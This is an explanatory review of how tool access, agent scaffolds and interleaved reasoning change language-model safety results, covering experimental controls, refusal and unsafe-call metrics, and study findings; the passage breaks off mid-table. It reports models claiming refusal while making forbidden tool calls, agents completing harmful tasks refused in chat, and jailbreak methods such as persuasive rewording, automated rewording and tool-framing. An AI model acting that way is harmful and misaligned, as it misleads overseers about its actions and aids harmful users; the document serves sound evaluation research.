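# How tool use and interleaved reasoning affect the safety behaviour of language models

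## From a chat answer to a loop of reasoning and actions

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece. In the early years of chatbots, it produced only an answer to each request. Developers trained these models to decline requests that could do harm, and researchers tested the training by sending harmful requests and reading the replies. Software around the model now also lets it search the web, run programs, query databases and send messages, and people usually call a model that works this way an agent. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and often again between actions.

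Tool use and interleaved reasoning can both affect safety. A model may refuse a request in conversation but carry it out when given tools. Reasoning between actions may help the model notice the harm, or it may help the model get past an obstacle. Experiments disagree about how often these effects occur. Some of the disagreement comes from the test setup, because two tests of "an agent" can give the model quite different text and judge quite different output.

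### How a tool call works

Direct prompting is the simplest arrangement. Someone sends the model one request and reads one text answer, with no tools and no loop.

To add a tool, a programmer first writes a tool schema, a machine-readable description of what the tool does. In OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, a schema has a name, a note on when and how to use the tool, and a list of the arguments it takes. A weather tool might be named `get_weather` and take a location. OpenAI's software inserts the schema as text into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the user's request, in a syntax the company has trained its models on. So tool exposure, meaning that the schemas are visible to the model, changes what the model reads even if it never uses a tool.

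The model can then reply in prose or with a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For a question about the weather in Paris, the call would name `get_weather` and give "Paris" as the location. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the model never runs anything on its own. The application reads the call, runs the operation and sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far and the result. The model receives the result as more text and responds with another call or a final answer. The application repeats this cycle as long as the model keeps making tool calls. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider's servers run the loop instead.

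The model receives only a tool's schema and result, not its code. A tool for exporting records can therefore give the model the same information whether it connects to a hospital database or to a dummy that returns invented patients. Safety researchers rely on this to record harmful calls without causing harm. Other software can also block a call before it runs.

The software and prompts that turn a model into an agent make up its scaffold, also called a harness. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used about the smallest scaffold possible, with only a set of tool schemas and a free choice between text and a tool call. Larger scaffolds add one or more of a planning module, a scratchpad and memory. Even a setting that nobody thinks of as part of the test can affect the results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes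 a scaffold for puzzle games that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. That case concerned skill at games, but safety tests of agents also use scaffolds, so their results may depend on such settings too.

### Reasoning between actions

The standard form of the reasoning-action loop is ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), which Yao and colleagues published in 2023. The model writes a thought about what to do, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result, called an observation. Then it writes the next thought. Prompting alone is enough to make many models follow this format.

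Newer models also learn the pattern in training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, trains models to mix reasoning with tool calls. The models then write reasoning text between tool calls as well as before the first one, which is called interleaved reasoning.

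Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* describes the same task with and without interleaved reasoning. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each, and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model reasons once at the start, then calls a calculator, queries a database and answers without reasoning again. With interleaving, it also reasons after the calculator returns 7,500 and after the database returns 5,200. Both versions make the same two calls, but interleaving lets the model consider each result before acting on it. This matters little for a simple calculation, but it could matter a lot if a tool returns a warning.

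According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, recent Claude models interleave reasoning with tool calls automatically in "adaptive" mode, in which the model decides when and how deeply to reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same ability in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* adds that a GPT-6 model can keep reasoning, or call other tools, while a slow tool is still running.

A turn runs from a user's message to the model's final answer and may contain dozens of tool calls. Within a turn, the large developers agree that the application should send the model's earlier reasoning back with each tool result, so that the model can still see it. Google enforces this for its Gemini 3 models. Google's *Thought Signatures* explains that the service rejects a request that lacks the encrypted record of the reasoning behind a tool call in the current turn. Between turns, the practice has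 shifted from discarding old reasoning to keeping it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* documents this change for the GPT models, while OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives an older-style rule for models whose weights anyone can download.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Kept by default from Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 onward, and in the Fable and Mythos models; older models see only the current turn's reasoning |
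| GPT (OpenAI) | Kept by default in GPT-5.6; earlier models default to the current turn only |
| Gemini (Google) | Used from Gemini 3.5 Flash onward, if the application sends the encrypted records back |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Kept during a tool loop, dropped after the final answer |

Applications do not always follow these instructions. MiniMax, the developer of the M2 model, complained that many applications failed to pass earlier reasoning back to the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that supports interleaved reasoning can therefore still lose its earlier reasoning in a particular scaffold.

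Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 fail if the application has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block of reasoning. Developers can choose to have the reasoning dropped instead, or use a separate feature to change tools mid-conversation. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop others from copying its models, but the rule also limits experimenters who want to change one thing partway through a conversation and keep the rest the same.

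### One request in four settings

Suppose a hospital employee asks a model to export the full records of every patient in a drug trial, and admits to having no permission to see them. This request is mild by the standards of safety research. It is a useful example because it makes sense both with and without tools, and *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tests models on closely similar requests.

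In plain chat, the model cannot access any records. It can decline, or it can help in words, for instance by writing a database query for the employee to run or explaining how to keep the export out of the access log. Any leak still depends on what the employee does next. An evaluator reads the reply and judges whether it is a refusal and, if not, how much harmful help it contains.

**Chat with reasoning.** The model now writes a passage of reasoning before its reply. It may note there that the employee lacks permission, or it may assume that somebody must have approved the export. The evaluator normally still judges the reply, since that is what the employee receives. The reasoning can serve as further evidence, but outsiders often cannot read it in full. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newest models return no readable reasoning unless the developer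 asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers summaries.

**Tools without reasoning.** The model now has two tools, `query_clinical_data` and `export_regulatory_document`, and reasoning is off. Its first output may be a call that asks for the dataset `patient_records`, with no text before it. The evaluator has both the calls and the text to judge. In a call, the arguments can matter as much as the tool. In the pharmaceutical scenarios of Cartagena and Teixeira, a model is allowed to use the query tool to fetch a summary of side effects but not the patient records. Gupta and colleagues wrote similar rules in advance for healthcare and other settings. A call breaks one of their rules if, for example, it switches on a flag for protected health information or fills the approval ticket field with something like "skip_approval".

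A model's text may contradict its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a run in which a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called both tools with forbidden arguments. An evaluator who read only the reply would have recorded a refusal.

This setting is disappearing from top-end models. Anthropic does not let developers turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and neither does OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Some other Claude models come close to this setting when the application forces them to use a tool, because they skip the reasoning and start the response with the tool call.

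**Tools with reasoning.** The run is now a sequence of steps, and the model can change course at several points. It may reason about the missing permission and stop before the first call. Or it may make the call and get an error because these records require an approval ticket. If its reasoning is interleaved with its calls, it can then consider the error, and might decide to report the problem to the employee or to try again with an invented ticket number. Neither choice arises in plain chat, because there is no error to read. The evaluator judges every call as well as the final reply, and can use the reasoning, where it is legible, to check whether the model noticed the problem. The order of the steps also matters, because a refusal after the export does not undo it.

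### What counts as safety behaviour

The patient-records request mostly tests for two outcomes, refusals and unsafe calls. In a refusal, the model declines to do what the user asked. Refusing is good behaviour only when the request is harmful, so a model that turns away an authorised doctor has failed. An unsafe call is a tool call that breaks a rule fixed before the test. Researchers generally count the attempt as an unsafe call, even if a dummy tool returns nothing real or a filter stops it.

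Harmful content is a wider category that includes dangerous instructions in a reply and private data that the model fetched and then repeated. Content and action can overlap, as in a search query, which is both text that the model writes and an action that it takes. Yang and colleagues therefore separately score refusal, the harmlessness of the whole response and the harmlessness of each search query. A model could search for the steps of a crime and still end with a harmless answer.

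A model can give biased or sycophantic answers even when the request is harmless. An answer is biased if it treats people or positions unfairly, as when an agent retrieves slanted articles about a group of patients and repeats the slant in its advice. An answer is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with the employee who insists that nobody needs permission for trial data. Tests that check for refusals or forbidden calls will usually miss both problems.

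In prompt injection, the user may be innocent. Someone else hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a free-text note in a patient's file. The instructions try to redirect the agent, perhaps to send the file to an outside address, and the model is judged by whether it obeys them. Yang and colleagues call prompt injection the most widely studied weakness of agents. It rarely arises in direct prompting, because outside text reaches the model only if the user pastes it in.

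These outcomes can change independently. A scaffold could make a model refuse less often without changing its resistance to injected instructions, so saying that tools make a model "less safe" means little without specifying which outcome they worsen.

### Why refusal training leaves the question open

Developers have taught refusal mainly through text. Broadly, people or other models compare possible replies to a harmful request, and training makes the model more likely to decline. Gupta and colleagues observe that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output), refusal training and jailbreak benchmarks all focus on harmful text. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise criticise testing for overwhelmingly scoring what models write.

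Models learn to use tools partly through separate training with a different aim. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, such as those for using the command line and editing files. In the search training that Yang and colleagues study, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the output mixes reasoning, searches and answers in the right format, but not on whether the output is harmful. When a model receives the patient-records request, some of its training may therefore favour declining in words, while other training favours finishing the task through tool calls.

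Refusal might still carry over to tool calls. If training on text gave the model a general sense of which requests are harmful, the model could apply that sense to its calls as well as its prose. But training may instead have tied refusal to the setting in which the model learned it, where a prose reply follows a user's message. A system message full of tool schemas and an instruction to use them creates a different setting. The form of the output differs too, since a model can emit a complete call without reaching the point where a phrase such as "I can't help with that" would normally begin.

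We cannot tell from the training method which of these accounts is right for a given model. The description above also may not fit the newest commercial systems as well as it fits published research, because companies that sell agents have strong reasons to include tool use in their safety training. Outsiders mostly cannot check how much they include.

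## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To find out whether refusal carries over to tool calls, an experimenter has to change only the tools, which is hard. In plain chat, the hospital employee's request for patient records might follow a one-line system message such as "You are a helpful assistant". In an agent, the same request might follow a long message about acting autonomously, several tool schemas and an instruction to use them. The evaluator would also check a log of calls as well as the reply. If the model refuses less often in the agent, any of these changes could be the reason.

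| What changes | Direct prompting | Typical agent run | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Short or absent | Describes an autonomous agent | Agent-style prompt with no tools |
| Wording of the request | Asks for help or information | Often names a tool or a task | Matched requests, ideally word for word |
| Visible schemas | None | One or more | Visible tools with an instruction to answer in text; irrelevant tools |
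| Instruction to act | None | "Use the tools" | Same schemas with and without the instruction |
| Returned content | None | Files, search results, errors | Fixed or empty tool results |
| Number of turns | One | Up to dozens | Number of steps set by the experimenter |
| Reasoning budget | One passage or none | Reasoning at every step | Equal token budgets for the whole run |
| Answer format | Prose | Structured calls, then prose | Same final format in both |
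| Scoring rule | A judge reads the reply | A program checks the calls | One rule for both, tried on harmless control tasks |

### Controls on what the model reads

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, isolate the effect of the system prompt by giving the model an agent's prompt but no tools. The prompt describes "an autonomous assistant operating in a live environment" and tells the model to issue tool calls rather than describe the steps. Even a prompt that researchers call neutral can push a model towards action. Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral prompt includes the sentence "Use the available tools to help with the user's request", because developers ordinarily write such prompts that way.

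The wording of the request is harder to hold fixed, since a natural request to an agent differs from a natural question to a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues match their requests by intent, but only the tool versions mention tools, and they name specific ones. A fall in refusals could therefore come partly from the more concrete wording. Rodríguez and colleagues leave the original request unchanged and add a short directive, either to answer in prose or to use the tools. They average the results over three phrasings of each directive, so that the outcome doesn't depend on any single one. When they compare conditions, they also drop requests that hint at a particular tool.

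Adding tool schemas makes a prompt longer, introduces a machine-readable format, and tells the model what it could do. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, built a control for each of these changes. To control for length, they padded a chat prompt with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the agent prompt. To control for format, they rewrote the schemas as plain text that kept the tools' names, purposes and arguments. To control for meaning, they kept the format but replaced the words in the schemas with pronounceable nonsense. However, they always added the role description, the tool instructions and the schemas in that order. Their estimate of the schemas' effect therefore applies to a prompt that already contains the instructions, and schemas alone might have a larger or smaller effect.

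Rodríguez and colleagues separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being told to use it by showing the model the tools but telling it to answer in English prose. In their first version, the system prompt still told the model to issue calls, which conflicted with the instruction to answer in prose, so they ran a second version without the sentence about calls.

If a harmless tool that cannot help with a question still changes the answer, then part of any "agent effect" has nothing to do with the power to do harm. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 easy questions and put each to six models with and without a related but useless tool, changing nothing else. One question is which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, and its tool looks up the current weather in a city.

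### Controls on what happens after the first call

A tool's output gives the model new material to read. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied models that read both images and text and could zoom in on an image. In a typical harmful request, the image shows a pickpocket at work and the user asks how to do the same. Zooming might crop out the evidence of harm, so the researchers made a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. The models failed to refuse about equally often with the real and the fake tool (34.0% and 34.2% on average), which suggests that cropping did not cause the failures. The fake tool still added a step and a second copy of the image, so this control cannot rule out an effect of longer transcripts. It also does not test search tools, which bring in text the user never supplied.

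Longer runs give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of making an unsafe call at each step, and the steps are independent. Over ten steps, its chance of making at least one unsafe call is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, whereas a chat test gives it only one chance to fail. Takehi and colleagues found more failures in runs with more tool calls, even among requests that the same model had refused without tools. But the model chose how many calls to make. A model that recognises the harm at once will usually refuse without calling anything, so the runs with no calls are bound to contain many refusals. To test the effect of run length properly, the experimenter would have to set the number of calls.

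Reasoning budgets often differ between conditions too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens (word pieces) of output in direct prompting and 2,048 in the scaffolds, but the actual runs differed. Such limits can remove data as well as reasoning. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had hit the output limit. A limit on each call also differs from a limit on the whole run, since five calls of 2,048 tokens add up to 10,240.

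### Answer format and scoring

Answer format can change a safety score more than many scaffolds do. Gringras gave models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety usually shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the shift reflects the combined effect of format and scoring. A cruder rule for detecting refusals would have reversed some of the study's findings.

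Most comparisons of chat with tools have this problem to some degree. Rodríguez and colleagues score chat replies with a judge model and tool runs with a program that looks for the relevant call, and they acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap. Takehi and colleagues score the final answer in both settings with the same judge, which agreed with human annotators on 97% of 100 sampled responses. Using one judge makes the comparison fairer, but they don't score the calls themselves. That omission hardly matters for a zoom tool, but it would matter a great deal for a tool that exports patient records, because the call itself could do harm.

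Harmless control tasks show how often a scoring rule raises a false alarm. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 3,887 legitimate requests, and their rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of them. The false alarm rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also rose from 1.8% under the neutral prompt to 7.7% under a prompt that encouraged tool use, so a difference of a few percentage points between those two prompts could come from false alarms alone. The rules of Gupta and colleagues flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

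### Tools and reasoning in a two-by-two design

Many agent tests switch on tools and reasoning together. A two-by-two design separates them by running the same requests in all four combinations. The outcome has to be one that every combination allows. An unsafe call will not do, because a model in plain chat cannot make any call. The share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse will do. Here are invented results for one model:

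| Failure to refuse (invented) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Tools on | 30% | 38% | +8 points |
| Effect of tools | +20 points | +32 points | |

The main effect of tools is the average of their effects with reasoning off and on, which is (20 + 32) / 2 = 26 points. The main effect of reasoning is (−4 + 8) / 2 = 2 points. The interaction measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. It is 32 − 20 = 12 points, or equally 8 − (−4) = 12.

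Reasoning makes this invented model safer in chat and less safe with tools, so a researcher who saw only the main effect would conclude that reasoning hardly matters. A researcher who compared only plain chat with a reasoning agent would see a rise from 10% to 38%, but could not tell how much of it came from tools and how much from reasoning. If tools are added first, they account for 20 of the 28 points and reasoning for 8. If reasoning is added first, it accounts for −4 points and tools for 32.

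With four groups of equal size and similar variability, the interaction as defined here has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many runs.

Experimenters also need to decide what "reasoning on" means. Interleaved reasoning requires tools, so a study of it needs another group in which the model has tools but reasons only before its first tool call. Some of the newest commercial models can't have reasoning turned off, so experimenters can test all four combinations of tools and reasoning only on other models.

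Takehi and colleagues ran a full two-by-two experiment on five commercial models, but crossed tools with prompt structure instead of with reasoning. With a minimal prompt, failures to refuse rose from 22.0% without tools to 25.8% with them. With a structured prompt, they rose from 22.1% to 26.3%. The main effects are 4.0 percentage points for tools and 0.3 for prompt structure, with an interaction of 0.4. For these models and images, prompt structure explains almost none of the difference.

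### The measures

Two studies can report very different numbers for the same behaviour because they divide by different totals. In the formulas below, N is the number of harmful requests, each run once in chat and once with tools, and n(...) is the number of runs or matched pairs that fit the description in the parentheses. The example is again invented and uses N = 100.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
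|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | n(refused) / N | 80% in chat, 30% with tools |
| Unsafe-call rate | n(at least one unsafe call) / N | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| GAP rate | n(refusal in text and unsafe call in the same run) / N | 6 / 100 = 6% |
| Conditional GAP rate | n(refusal in text and unsafe call in the same run) / n(refusal in text, with tools) | 6 / 30 = 20% |
| Conditioned divergence | n(refused in chat and unsafe call in the matched tool run) / n(refused in chat) | 28 / 80 = 35% |
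| Attempted violations | n(forbidden call made, blocked or not) / N | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Completed violations | n(forbidden call took effect) / N | 15 / 100 = 15% |

The GAP rate doesn't require a chat run, because it compares a model's words with its actions within one run with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira take the words from the final reply, after the last call, and do not count a reply as a refusal if it reveals planted personal data. If a model makes a forbidden call and then reveals private data in its reply, they score this worse outcome as a leak. A GAP rate of zero can be a bad sign, because a model that never refuses in words scores zero even if it makes forbidden calls.

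Conditioned divergence compares a model's behaviour in chat with its behaviour when using tools. Gupta and colleagues restrict it to requests the model refused in chat, so that rarely refusing does not in itself raise or lower a model's score. Models are still not fully comparable, because one that refuses little may refuse only the most blatant requests, and its score then covers a different set of requests from a stricter model's. Some of the divergence may also be random variation. If a model refuses each request with 80% probability, it will comply with about 20% of the requests it refused in chat when asked again in chat. Running the chat condition twice would show how much of the divergence is due to this variation.

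Counts of attempted and completed violations differ when something blocks the call. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on transfers and a ban on splitting a payment to avoid the limit. One version blocks forbidden transfers, and the other records them but lets them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed them in 41% of cases in the permissive one.

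These figures come from separate runs, so they do not mean half of the attempts failed. Yu and colleagues intended the model to see the same information in both versions, and they used settings meant to remove randomness. Yet in their printed example, the model makes two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive bank and tries one transfer of $2,000 in the blocking one, so something besides the block seems to have differed. Counting both outcomes in the same run avoids this problem.

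### A model that rarely acts can look safe

A run cannot contain an unsafe call unless it contains a call. The unsafe-call rate therefore splits exactly into two parts:

P(unsafe call) = P(call) × P(unsafe call | call)

P(call) is the model's call propensity, and the last term is the share of runs with calls in which at least one call is unsafe. Consider three invented models, tested on harmful requests and on harmless ones that need a tool:

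| Model (invented) | Calls a tool, harmful requests | Unsafe, given a call | Unsafe-call rate | Calls a tool, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% | 22% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 27% | 92% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90% |

Model A has a lower unsafe-call rate than Model B only because it rarely calls tools on any request. When it does call a tool on a harmful request, it nearly always breaks a rule. If a new scaffold made A call tools as often as B does (90% of the time), and 90% of A's calls were still unsafe, its unsafe-call rate would be 81%. That share could change, since the extra calls would come on requests where A previously made none.

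Model C has the same results as A on harmful requests but, unlike A, readily uses tools for legitimate work. A refusal should look like this, with the model holding back because the request is harmful. Only the last column separates the two models, so readers cannot tell caution from inactivity if a study reports call rates for harmful requests alone.

Real models show the same ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues report that Command-R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called tools on 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. So Command-R was reluctant to use tools in general, but more so on harmful requests. In Cartagena and Teixeira's data, the share of runs free of forbidden calls ranges from 21% to 80% across six models. Among runs with at least one call, it ranges only from 11% to 24%. They conclude that the leading model, Claude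 Sonnet 4.5, mainly avoids tools, which may be right. But removing every run without a call also removes every run in which the model refused before acting, so the narrower range does not show that the models are equally good at recognising harm.

### Failing at a task is not refusing it

A chatbot that replies "I can't send emails" may have no objection to the email. Rodríguez and colleagues faced this problem because their requests came from a benchmark of tasks for agents, and in chat, where the tools are missing, a model can truthfully reply that it has no access. They count a reply as a refusal if it objects to the harm, even if it also mentions missing access, and as a non-refusal if it cites only missing access. On harmless requests in chat, Gemma-4-12B cited only its lack of access 44.5% of the time. Counting those replies as refusals would have made models look far more cautious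 in chat than they were, and adding tools would then have appeared to reduce caution that was never there. Some replies are hard to classify this way, because the Llama models often refuse without giving a reason.

Tools can also cause failures that resemble refusals. Paturi and colleagues found that the six models they tested answered 98.2% of the easy questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with a useless tool available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. Without a tool, it could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. If a safety test counted every non-answer as a refusal, the useless tool would make the models look much safer. The effect varied widely between models, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no answers.

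In tool runs, a model may also accept a harmful task but fail to complete it because it calls the wrong function or runs out of tokens. A scoring rule that checks only for one particular harmful call will count that run as safe, even though a more capable model that was equally willing would have done the harm. Evaluators need at least three categories: refusal, compliance and failed attempt. It also helps to test a harmless version of each task, because if the model can't complete that version, its failure on the harmful one is little evidence of safety.

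### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Some comparisons find almost no change when tools or a scaffold are added. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, so a test with too little data may miss a real one. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and the same statistics apply when comparing one model with and without tools.

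Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether a filter that blocks forbidden calls also discourages models from attempting them, and found no significant change in any model. Each group had about 252 runs, enough to detect a difference of 10 to 13 points with 80% probability. They therefore conclude that they detected no deterrent effect, but that a smaller one could exist. The test may be less sensitive than the number of runs suggests, because the runs come from 42 scenarios, each in two wordings and repeated three times, and repeats of one scenario tend to give similar results.

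An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two conditions differ by at least a margin chosen in advance, say 2 points either way. The researcher must then show that the true difference is smaller than that. In the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), the researcher has to reject both a difference of +2 points or more and a difference of −2 points or less. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

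A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent. Gringras found that a ReAct scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average across six models and four benchmarks. The drop was significant (p = 0.017) but also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, so the effect was probably real but small on average. This result applies to the scaffold rather than to tool use itself, because only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with step records contained a tool call.

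The choice of margin needs to be justified. An increase of two percentage points may be negligible for a model that fails to refuse 30% of harmful requests. But for a model that fails to refuse 1%, an increase to 2.5% would fall within a two-point margin even though it more than doubles the failures.

Passing such a test can take more requests than many safety studies use. When the same requests go through both conditions, the number needed is roughly

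n ≈ 8.56 × d / m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of requests whose verdict changes in either direction. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. Singh uses the same formula with 6.18 in place of 8.56 and also describes the chance as 80%, but the estimate has to clear both ends of the margin, so the smaller number gives only about 60%. If verdicts change on 12% of requests and the margin is 2 points, the study needs about 2,570 requests. Halving the margin multiplies the number by four, and any true difference above zero raises it further.

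The share d matters because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. When Paturi and colleagues placed an earlier tool exchange in the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by only 3.4 points, from 59.4% to 56.0%. But the model got 81 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and 64 right that it had previously got wrong. In a safety test, the same pattern would mean that the model had started complying with some harmful requests and refusing others, while its refusal rate barely changed.

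## The same request with and without tools

Outsiders cannot inspect commercial models, so most researchers study them by sending a request, recording the output, and sending the request again under different conditions. These experiments have found that many agents do things the same models decline to help with in chat, but the gap between the two settings ranges from zero to 70 percentage points. Much of that variation depends on what else changed when the experimenters added tools.

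### The first agent tests

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, covering fraud, harassment, cybercrime and eight other kinds of harm. In one, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger online and order a fake passport by email. Each task takes between two and eight dummy tools to complete. Agents get partial credit for harmful steps, so one that accepts a task but does it badly scores lower than one that completes it. A judge model separately checks whether the agent refused.

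Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests, GPT-4o 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. To see how much the agent setting affected refusals, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote similar requests that could be answered in plain text, and compared four models on both versions.

| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
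| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Every percentage here is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each was calculated from 44 requests, although Andriushchenko and colleagues mention 76 tasks. If so, GPT-4o refused ten more requests in chat than as an agent, and each Claude model refused three more. For any single model, a difference of three requests could easily be chance. The wording also changed along with the tools, and the standard system prompt for agents included instructions to call all necessary tools and not to ask the user follow-up questions.

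A cleaner comparison in the same work kept the request and the tools fixed and used a setting that pushes the model to make a tool call. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3%, and GPT-4o's from 48.9% to 40.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 85.2% to 80.3%, but its harm score doubled, from 13.5% to 26.9%. Based on the published averages, runs without a refusal account for about 17 of the 26.9 points, so the other 10 must come from runs that the judge counted as refusals. When nothing forced a call, refused runs added almost no harm. With the setting on, the model apparently carried out part of some tasks while also declining them. Forcing a call makes some of this inevitable, but the result shows that a refusal rate can be a poor measure of what an agent does.

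### Agents with a web browser

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested 100 harmful behaviours on agents that operate a web browser, mostly on imitation websites. When the researchers rewrote refused requests by hand to make them more persuasive, an agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours and one built on o1-preview pursued 63.

Rewriting the requests raised the number of behaviours the agents attempted from 74 to 98 for GPT-4o and from 13 to 63 for o1-preview. Direct requests alone give a better measure of the browser's effect. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed much less, attempting 11% and 10% as agents.

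The browser requests were more concrete than the chat requests. A chat user might ask for a blackmail letter, while the browser user asks the agent to write one and send it to a particular address. But this wording probably does not explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues gave the browser versions to models that had dummy tools, such as one for sending email, but no browser agent, the models resisted about as well as they did in plain chat. The researchers also put nearly 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page's source code in front of each chat request, and only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Neither tool schemas nor long inputs were enough by themselves to produce the gap. This fits the small effect of tools in Takehi and colleagues' image experiment.

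Something else in the browser agent must have mattered, perhaps its system prompt, the web pages it read or the repeated steps. Judging by the logs, the repeated steps probably mattered in at least some runs. When asked to register an account with fake personal details, an agent built on o1-mini refused three times, started to fill in the form and then refused again. A chat test would have ended at the first refusal, but the browser scaffold allowed up to ten steps and continued after a refusal, so the model had to keep refusing to stay safe.

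Other researchers have since found similar gaps. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, though the underlying model refused all of them in chat. The survey also reports that attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often on average when Saha and colleagues wrapped a model in a coding agent.

### The same words sent to a chemistry agent

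In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) avoided the wording problem by sending identical requests to four GPT models and to five scientific agents built on those models. The 50 requests asked for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any of the answers gave harmful help. The table shows how many percentage points each agent added to the success rate of the model alone.

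| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each request counts for two percentage points, so most of the small differences are noise. The large ones are too big to be noise: GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests by itself and on 72% inside DrugAgent. Its rate did not change inside STELLA, so putting a model in a scientific agent is not enough to cause the increase. Each agent adds its own instructions, context, tools and pattern of repeated model calls, and Lee and colleagues say they do not yet know which of these is responsible.

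Greater skill could explain part of the increase, because a harmful answer requires some knowledge of chemistry. On a test of hard science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 68% in ChemToolAgent and 70% in Biomni. But gains that small are unlikely to explain a rise in harmful help from 2% to 20% or more, so the agents probably also made the model less likely to refuse.

The increases shrink in the later models and disappear in GPT-6-Luna. OpenAI may have improved its safety training for agents, but the experiment cannot confirm that this is the cause. GPT-6-Luna was still more vulnerable with an agent when Lee and colleagues used an automated attack that rewords a request after each failure, using the model's previous answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests without an agent and on 8% to 30% with one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. Lee and colleagues ran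 this attack only once because of its cost, but all five agents made both models easier to attack.

### Requests phrased as tool operations

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* describes an experiment that deliberately varied the wording of requests, using 1,040 pairs across 13 categories of harm. One request in each pair stated a harmful aim directly, and the other expressed the same aim as a series of tool operations that each looked legitimate. The test primed the models to act as agents.

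| Model | Refused, stated directly | Refused, as tool operations | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
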